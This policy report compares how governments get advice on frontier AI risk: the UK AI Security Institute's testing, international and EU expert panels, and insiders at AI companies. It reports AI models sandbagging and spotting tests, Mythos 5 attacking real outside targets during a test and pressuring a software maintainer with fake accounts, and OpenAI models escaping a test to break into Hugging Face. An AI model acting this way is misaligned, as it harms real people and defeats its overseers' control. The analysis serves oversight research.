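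The estimate is also easy to misuse as a forecast. It shows how long open models took to reach the level that closed models had in late 2025 and early 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Adding 4 to 7 months to Mythos Preview's announcement in April would put an open equivalent between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.

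The team also found that a full run on the company network cost about $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness.

A minister can use the result without following any of this. AISI concluded that defenders have only a short time to prepare, and it repeated the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and use AI for defence. A minister with only outside data would have thought defenders had less time than they did. That data, which AISI had cited in its trends report, covered general performance and put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025. AISI's own cyber tests at around that time put it at six to ten months.

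### Staff and money

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. That is generous for the civil service, but AI companies can pay several times as much, so AISI depends on people who want the work for reasons other than pay.

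AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, along with £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Other countries get some benefit from this spending, because governments that can't afford a large team can borrow methods from one that can. Several national institutes use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) free software for running evaluations. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network of testing bodies, including Kenya and Singapore. The network completed its first guidance on good testing in July.

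### What governments can demand

British testers have no legal right to see a closed model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the testers rely on the companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. The AI Security Institute doesn't seem to want to become a regulator. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

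In September 2026, goodwill was not enough to get AISI access to new models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. This request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior official said it applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies", although OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. On 22 September, the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get those either.

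The White House then reversed its position, and American developers can again give AISI early access without falling out with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That was short, but it came during a busy period for new models, and the British government could do little except ask for it to end.

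AISI can still test a closed model after its launch, as any customer can, but probably with the filters on, which would make the model look less capable. It can examine open models properly whenever it likes, but they trail the leading models by several months. It needs permission to examine the leading models properly.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. By October, AISI was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave its forerunner up to $10 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what the British taskforce had received a year before. CAISI's testing is largely voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that companies could choose whether to take part in the White House's framework for testing hacking abilities.

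However, the American government has a lot of informal power. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) described the government as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 9 October, the government's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. A company that needs the administration's cooperation will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

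The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough to show that a developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do it, and can ask for access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

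But these powers apply mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, so they are less useful for seeing a model before its launch. The AI Office also needs people who know how to use the access it gets. The Commission said in 2025 that the office employed more than 125 people, but this included lawyers, economists and policy specialists.

| Body | Size | Power to test a closed model | Access in practice |
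|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | None | Often before launch, if the company agrees and the White House doesn't object |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its forerunner in 2024 | Voluntary framework | Strong White House influence over American companies |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, including non-technical staff | Can demand access, with fines for refusal | Mainly models on the EU market |

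Britain is therefore stronger in testing staff than in legal power, and the EU may have the opposite problem. A law like the EU's would help AISI deal with a reluctant company, but it would help less if the US government told an American company not to comply.

Testers who depend on companies' goodwill for access to future models could also be reluctant to embarrass those companies. There is little sign of this so far, since AISI has publicly named Anthropic and OpenAI models that misbehaved.

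### What the tests can miss

A model's failure in a test can be hard to interpret, as with Cooling Tower, and AISI accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do. For example, one model reached the same score with 13% as many tokens once it had better tools and instructions. An attacker who put more work into the tools and instructions than AISI did could get better results from the same model.

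Findings also age quickly. AISI said in its trends report that frontier models still struggled with realistic, multi-stage cyber challenges. The newest models in that report dated from October 2025, and by the following April Mythos Preview could take over an entire simulated network. AISI's statement was accurate when it was made, but a minister who still relied on it that April would have been badly wrong.

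A harder problem is that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model might then "sandbag", or deliberately do badly to seem less capable. AISI found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly. By late 2025 it had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted, but it may have missed cases. It tried two detection methods, one based on what the model writes and the other on its internal activity, and both became less accurate when a larger model did a more complicated task.

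Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour in other ways. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) took a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved badly and replayed it with newer Claude models. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The result alone doesn't show whether they are better behaved or just better at spotting tests.

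But this objection applies to every kind of adviser. A panel or chief scientific adviser who reads the published results will see the same misleading score and be less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

### The July 2026 test

The original test is also evidence about how well AISI does its job. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the companies' filters. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, reports that models acted against real people or organisations outside the test 19 times, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and an OpenAI model took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a matching count for Mythos 5, nine of its 43 runs.

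In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI made several mistakes. Nobody was watching the runs live, so AISI didn't notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July, until its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then shut everything down within an hour. They had also set the task up wrongly in some runs, so that it appeared to the model to be impossible within the rules. However, the model also broke the rules in some runs where the task was set up correctly.

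AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved, even though it tells ministers how fast models are improving.

Outside experts disagree about how bad this was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, accepted the point about monitoring but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice."

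Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by the company's models during misconfigured tests, one of them in January 2026. Anthropic missed the January case in its first search, of about 141,000 records, and found it only in August, while AISI found its own problem in three days.

The AI Security Institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, it reported that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its work.

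Its researchers also investigated why the model had behaved this way by rebuilding the situation as a simulation and running it again (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would hurt real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and advised testers not to excuse bad behaviour merely because a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

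This is useful advice, and only people who can build and rerun such a test could have produced it. It seems that AISI is very good at finding out what models do but was not careful enough about containing them in July.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Even a well-run test before launch may come too late. AISI said in October that risks were now appearing during development, before companies have anything to release. A government that tests only finished products would not know if a company had been using a powerful model internally for months.

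In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, METR used this access to estimate from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This would be very hard to learn from outside the company.

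Preparing to share records with outsiders can also help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic discovered the January incident while gathering records to share with METR.

AISI's published work depends much more on testing the models themselves. AISI gets "priority access to top models", but nothing it has published describes its staff working inside a developer on the same terms as METR. The EU can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for, whereas someone working inside a company can come across things that nobody thought to request.

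Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't turn them away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it and does not answer to any minister. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for keeping the evidence from the public, but it is a much weaker one for keeping it from governments. Giving state testers the same access, with a duty of secrecy, would deal with this problem, although the United States might object to British officials working inside its leading AI companies.

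### From a test result to a decision

People who are good at testing models may have no special skill at deciding what to do about them. A minister deciding whether to restrict open models, for example, needs to know more than the estimated gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI lists the danger of misuse, but also benefits including private use, low cost and some of its own safety research. The minister has to judge how much those benefits are worth, whether other countries would follow and how quickly hospitals and power companies can improve their security.

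AISI's staff are already close to these decisions. The Cabinet Office gave Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, a second role as security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, and AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister in November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute do more, including helping to set the standards for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. They accept that widening its role would take a deliberate political decision, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff.

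Testers who brief a minister in person can stop the minister from treating the figure of 4 to 7 months as a forecast, or from assuming that a model which failed a test is safe. But the minister could give the testers' views on regulation or trade the same weight as their test results, even though the evidence for those views may be much weaker. Testers can reduce this risk by saying which parts of their advice come from measurements and which are their own opinion.

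## The case for independent expert panels

AISI's testers work for the British government and need permission from American companies to examine the strongest models properly. A professor on an expert panel can publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing their job or their access to the next model. Supporters of panels want people with that independence to weigh the evidence, because other governments and the public are then more likely to believe their conclusions.

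Panels also make better use of scarce experts. Few governments could hire a team like AISI's, and even the European Commission is short of people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. The Commission has appointed 60 outside scientists to help, many of whom would probably not have taken a full-time job in Brussels. Countries without any testers have even more to gain, because a shared assessment gives Rwanda, for example, the same evidence as Germany. The UN's panel on AI has warned that countries without scientific evidence to inform their policies will be at a greater disadvantage, according to IPS (2026).

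Panels may also handle disagreement better than a single adviser. A generalist can tell a minister that experts are split, as GO-Science did in 2023, but may struggle to say which side has the better evidence. Panel members know enough to challenge each other and work out whether they disagree about the facts or only about how much risk to accept.

Governments have set up three panels that cover frontier AI, and have given them quite different jobs.

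### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has led the International AI Safety Report since the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, mostly from universities, research institutes and nonprofits. They sent drafts to specialists in each subject, then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers then decided which comments to accept.

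Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to the review panel. A nominee can be a working scientist. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*. China nominated someone but the United States did not, although most of the leading AI developers are American.

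The nominees could give only technical feedback. The writers had "full discretion over its content", so no government could remove a finding it disliked. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

The report isn't completely separate from government, though. The UK commissioned it, as the sustainable development institute IISD points out, and nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work at AISI. The project therefore relies on one government for much of its staff, although this doesn't give ministers control over its conclusions.

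Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies, such as China's and Britain's, to support the same document. But readers can easily mistake evidence for advice. IISD told its readers that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. Bengio and colleagues may have meant only that several imperfect safeguards work better together than any does alone, but most readers would take that as advice.

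To publish more often, the team also added two shorter "Key Updates" between the annual editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly because the UN panel would be looking at AI's broader effects.

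### What the report tells ministers about biological weapons

One of the report's main findings is that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

The companies did add the safeguards, but it is still unknown whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. The finding includes no claim that anyone has done so.

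Testers can't directly test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, because they would have to ask volunteers to make one. They use safer substitutes, such as AISI's virology planning trial, but a person can write a good plan and still fail in the laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues also found that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model that did badly in a test could be more dangerous than it looked, so a minister should be less comfortable concluding that the danger is speculative.

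The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. This account is honest, and it would show a minister why the experts can't give a straight answer. But a harm that experts "could not rule out" might have a one in ten chance of happening or a one in ten thousand chance, and those call for very different responses.

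The report is even vaguer about the future. According to its summary, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Hardly any outcome could prove this wrong. Bengio seems to have recognised the problem, since the 2026 edition uses new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

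### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its remit is much broader than frontier safety, and its first report also covered the economy, human rights and child safety, among other subjects.

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says their three-year term runs until February 2029. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

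The General Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American vote matters far more than a single vote normally would, because the panel can't compel anyone to give it information and the US government has a lot of influence over the companies that hold that information.

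The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than five months after the members' terms began. Its main warning was that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. The panel will publish its first full report in 2027. Guterres's immediate message to governments was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a short brief about it on 21 September, rather than waiting for 2027. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument. Researchers had long said that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it. Bengio said that all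 three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory."

The members considered two explanations. The simpler was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which it could fix. The other was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing, which would be much harder to fix. The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control, but said this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

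### How the EU chooses its panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has a narrower job than the UN panel, but it has legal powers. It advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the Act, mainly for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the AI Act's panel of independent experts. The Commission selects up to 60 members through a public call, for renewable two-year terms. Members need up-to-date expertise in AI, its effects or another subject relevant to the Act. They can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests.

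At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, as long as suitable people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. These quotas could keep out a strong candidate from a large country, but they also make it harder for smaller countries to dismiss the panel as other countries' project. The Commission was able to use the remaining places to recruit people like Bengio, who is Canadian.

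The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The process has six steps:

1. Members draft an alert, which they can do without waiting for the AI Office to ask. They must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.
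2. They name a contact at the developer, set out the facts and give their reasons.
3. The panel votes. With 60 members, at least 31 must be in favour.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure system. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it, but if the office asks for more information, the two weeks run from when that information arrives.
5. The AI Office either closes the alert or decides to act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. Before doing any of this it has to tell the AI Board, where the member states sit.
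6. If the office acts, up to three panel members advise the Commission on what to do.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The developer then has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

The panel itself can't restrict a model. Officials can reject its warning, but they have to decide within a fixed time, whereas a minister can ignore the International AI Safety Report.

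If a third of the panel's members agree, the member leading a task can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The AI Office can refuse the request, and only the task's leader and up to two colleagues may read the documents. When the panel votes on an alert that relies on them, most members may have to trust the account of the few who have read them.

### Has the panel sent an alert?

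There is no public record of an alert from the AI Act scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* covers the panel's work up to 23 November 2026 and doesn't mention one. The rules don't expressly require the Commission to announce alerts, so a confidential one is possible.

The panel has influenced enforcement in a less formal way. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

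An alert would have added little here because the AI Office was already investigating. The panel's power to issue alerts will matter most when officials have missed a danger or would prefer to ignore it, and nobody has yet seen the panel in that situation.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained its full powers to investigate. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

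### Does seeking agreement weaken warnings?

Forty or sixty experts will rarely agree on a strong statement, so critics worry that panels settle for a weak one that nobody objects to. The line about AI progress slowing, continuing or accelerating looks like an example, since a single adviser who thought acceleration was likely could have said so.

The UN panel's brief is good evidence on the other side. The panel's members come from every region, yet they concluded that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". It probably helped that they were looking at one well-documented event in July, which experts can agree on more easily than forecasts for 2030.

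The International AI Safety Report doesn't require full agreement either among its contributors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical. Neither could veto the text. This prevents the most cautious reviewer from deciding what goes in the report, but it gives the chair and lead writers a lot of influence over its tone, and a government that dislikes a conclusion can blame them for it.

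### The comparison with the climate panel

People often hold up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, as a model for scientific advice on AI. Its reports have given governments with opposing interests a common account of the science. For each major report, hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research alongside their normal jobs. They use fixed terms for uncertainty, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

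The IPCC's record also shows that the worry about weak warnings is reasonable, and that a panel can improve. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists did not understand well enough to quantify. Anyone who read only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2021 the IPCC again gave a likely range, but added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 with very high emissions. AI panels could likewise give their best estimate and, separately, the worst outcome they can't rule out.

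Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, whereas the nominees who reviewed the International AI Safety Report did not approve any of its text. Line-by-line approval is slow and can soften the wording, but afterwards it's hard for a government to reject what its own delegates accepted. Without it, the AI report's writers could work faster and more freely, but their report has less of the authority that makes the IPCC useful in negotiations.

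The IPCC takes five to eight years to produce a full set of reports. The basic physics of the climate doesn't change in that time, but a frontier model can be out of date within months.

The biggest difference between climate science and AI is the evidence. Climate scientists can check each other's temperature records, while AI companies keep much of the important data to themselves. An AI model can also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem scientists don't have when they measure the climate.

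### Part-time members

Most members of the EU panel work in academia, and all of them have to fit panel work around other commitments. The Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they aren't paid for alerts they initiate themselves, even though these are the most likely to contain something officials don't want to hear. At the November meeting, nearly six months after their appointment, the members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects.

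Paying for alerts would be a cheap improvement, though the Commission would have to stop people from drafting weak ones for the money. It could, for example, pay only for drafts that a third of the panel thought worth pursuing.

One advantage of part-time panel work is that members keep doing research. Someone who tests models for most of the week will know more about current methods than someone who left to become a full-time adviser two years ago. The EU panel includes Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such a panel can therefore provide hands-on, contributory expertise without governments having to employ the experts.

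### The same people on several panels

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Three other members of the EU panel, Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz and Charlotte Stix, had formal roles in the 2026 safety report, and six more, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, were informal reviewers. Together with Bengio, they make up ten of the EU panel's 60 members, according to the panel's and the report's lists of names.

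Panels that draw on the same experts are less likely to repeat each other's work by accident, and the field has only so many people who understand model evaluations. But a minister who sees three panels reach the same conclusion may think that three separate groups have checked it. If the same few people shaped all three reports, they could have made the same mistake each time. Panels could reduce this risk by giving important chapters to reviewers who haven't worked on the other reports.

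Governments may soon create another body that overlaps with the existing panels. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described a proposal by Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Its backers would need to explain what it could do that the existing panels can't. Monitoring might be a good answer, since neither the UN panel nor the safety report's team tests models itself.

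Members' financial links are another concern. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are weaker than working for a company, and the panel's brief was critical of OpenAI, but the donors could still have influence. People can invest in AI and also fear it, so their influence could make a panel more alarmed as easily as less. A rule like the EU's, which requires every member to publish a declaration of interests, would at least let readers judge for themselves.

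### Reliance on published evidence

Panels mostly assess what other people have written. The safety report is a synthesis of existing research, so it can't include experiments that companies haven't shared. AISI can at least run its own tests, and METR can look at Anthropic's internal records.

The Hugging Face brief was possible because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. They think the company was legally required to report this incident but might not have to report others. If a company kept a similar break-in quiet, a panel might have nothing to assess.

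The EU panel is better placed because it can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, but the Commission still has to rely on what the company sends. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three policy groups and several researchers argue that the Act's toughest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims.

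Letting companies review drafts helps only a little. Anthropic and OpenAI could correct mistakes in the safety report, but they did not have to tell the writers about unpublished results that would have changed the report's conclusions.

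## The case for advisers from AI companies and the security services

A company's own researchers know how well an unfinished model performs, which safeguards have failed in private tests and how much their work is speeding up. Panels and outside testers usually learn these things late, if at all. Security agencies know who is trying to misuse AI, and how. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can show that a model can take over a company network, but it can't tell from a test whether a hostile state is already using AI to do this.

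The strongest argument for taking advice from people in AI companies and the security services is that they know things a government can't learn from anyone else. A chief scientific adviser can ask excellent questions about the published evidence and still be months behind. Insiders can also answer a minister the same day, because they don't have to negotiate access or read up first. In a crisis, a government that relies on published evidence may learn about a danger no sooner than the people who want to exploit it.

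### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence for this view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had employee-like access to the company for the study. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw test results for unreleased Anthropic models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

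The main measure was an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

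METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the work from accelerating further over the next year.

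A minister could use this estimate even though it is so uncertain. Suppose a new law takes 18 months to pass and come into force. If the pace of progress has doubled, models will improve in that time as much as they used to in three years. At 1.3 times the old pace, they will improve by just under two years' worth, and at three times the old pace by four and a half. These figures apply to well-specified tasks, so they may exaggerate how much better models are getting at messier work.

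Outsiders who read only Anthropic's public reports would have had a less accurate picture than METR, which also read a private version of the August report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but many readers would have imagined something well short of two.

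The difference matters because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the company's earlier risk report, from February, which it said did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

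The best evidence for listening to insiders also shows why governments shouldn't rely on them alone. The important information was inside Anthropic, but outsiders with access to it gave the public a clearer account than the company had. Their work took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, which any large government could afford. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for governments than lack of money.

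METR still needed the company's staff to explain what the data meant, and the staff were sometimes unsure themselves. A state tester with a legal right to read everything would probably learn much less if nobody at the company wanted to help.

### How company knowledge gets into government

A government can get company knowledge most quickly by speaking to a chief executive. President Trump met the leaders of the largest American AI companies about a week before he announced an AI task force on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. Such meetings help governments find out what companies plan and what they will agree to, but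 are less useful for checking facts because the companies choose what to mention.

A government can also appoint someone from the industry. In January 2025 the Prime Minister made the technology investor Matt Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post filled by direct appointment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Clifford already knew government well, having been one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the 2023 AI Safety Summit while running Entrepreneur First, which helps people build start-ups and find investors, according to a UK Parliament transcript from November 2023. Direct appointment lets a Prime Minister bring in a busy expert quickly, but without an open competition, nobody has to explain why this person was chosen over others.

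Companies can also lend employees to government departments on secondment for a fixed period, often while continuing to pay them. The department gets someone with current knowledge, but that person will soon return to the company and may not want to annoy their managers. Hiring former employees, as AISI does, avoids this problem, although their knowledge of the company starts to go out of date when they leave.

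### Who sits on the President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of volunteers from outside the federal government, is the most prominent example of company leaders giving formal advice. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) lists the 13 people Trump appointed in March 2026. The council can have up to 24 members, but the White House does not appear to have named any more by late October, the date of its official page, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

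Eight of the 13 have a post or a large stake in a company that builds AI, designs chips for it, supplies computing equipment or invests in AI firms:

| Members | Connection to AI | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google's parent company) | Builds AI models | 2 |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) | Designs AI chips | 2 |
| Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell) | Supplies data centres or servers | 3 |
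| Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) | Invests in AI companies | 1 |
| Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Nuclear or fusion energy | 2 |
| John Martinis, David Friedberg, Fred Ehrsam | No main post at an AI or chip company | 3 |

A stricter count, limited to people at companies that build models or design chips, gives four. A looser count could also include the two energy executives, since data centres need a lot of electricity. Brin no longer runs Alphabet, Google's parent, but Nextgov's *Trump names CEOs, nuclear fusion founders and Nobel laureate* (2026) notes that he is on its board.

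Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but usually of a different kind. Of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists, five ran research or technology at their companies, and only two were chief executives. The current council has one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, and at least nine billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. Four members have PhDs, according to *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations.

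A chief executive knows a lot about what a company intends to build and how much it will spend, but a head of research is more likely to know why a safeguard failed. PCAST also has nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models. The council therefore has most of the conflicts of interest that come with industry advisers but lacks some of the knowledge that is supposed to justify appointing them.

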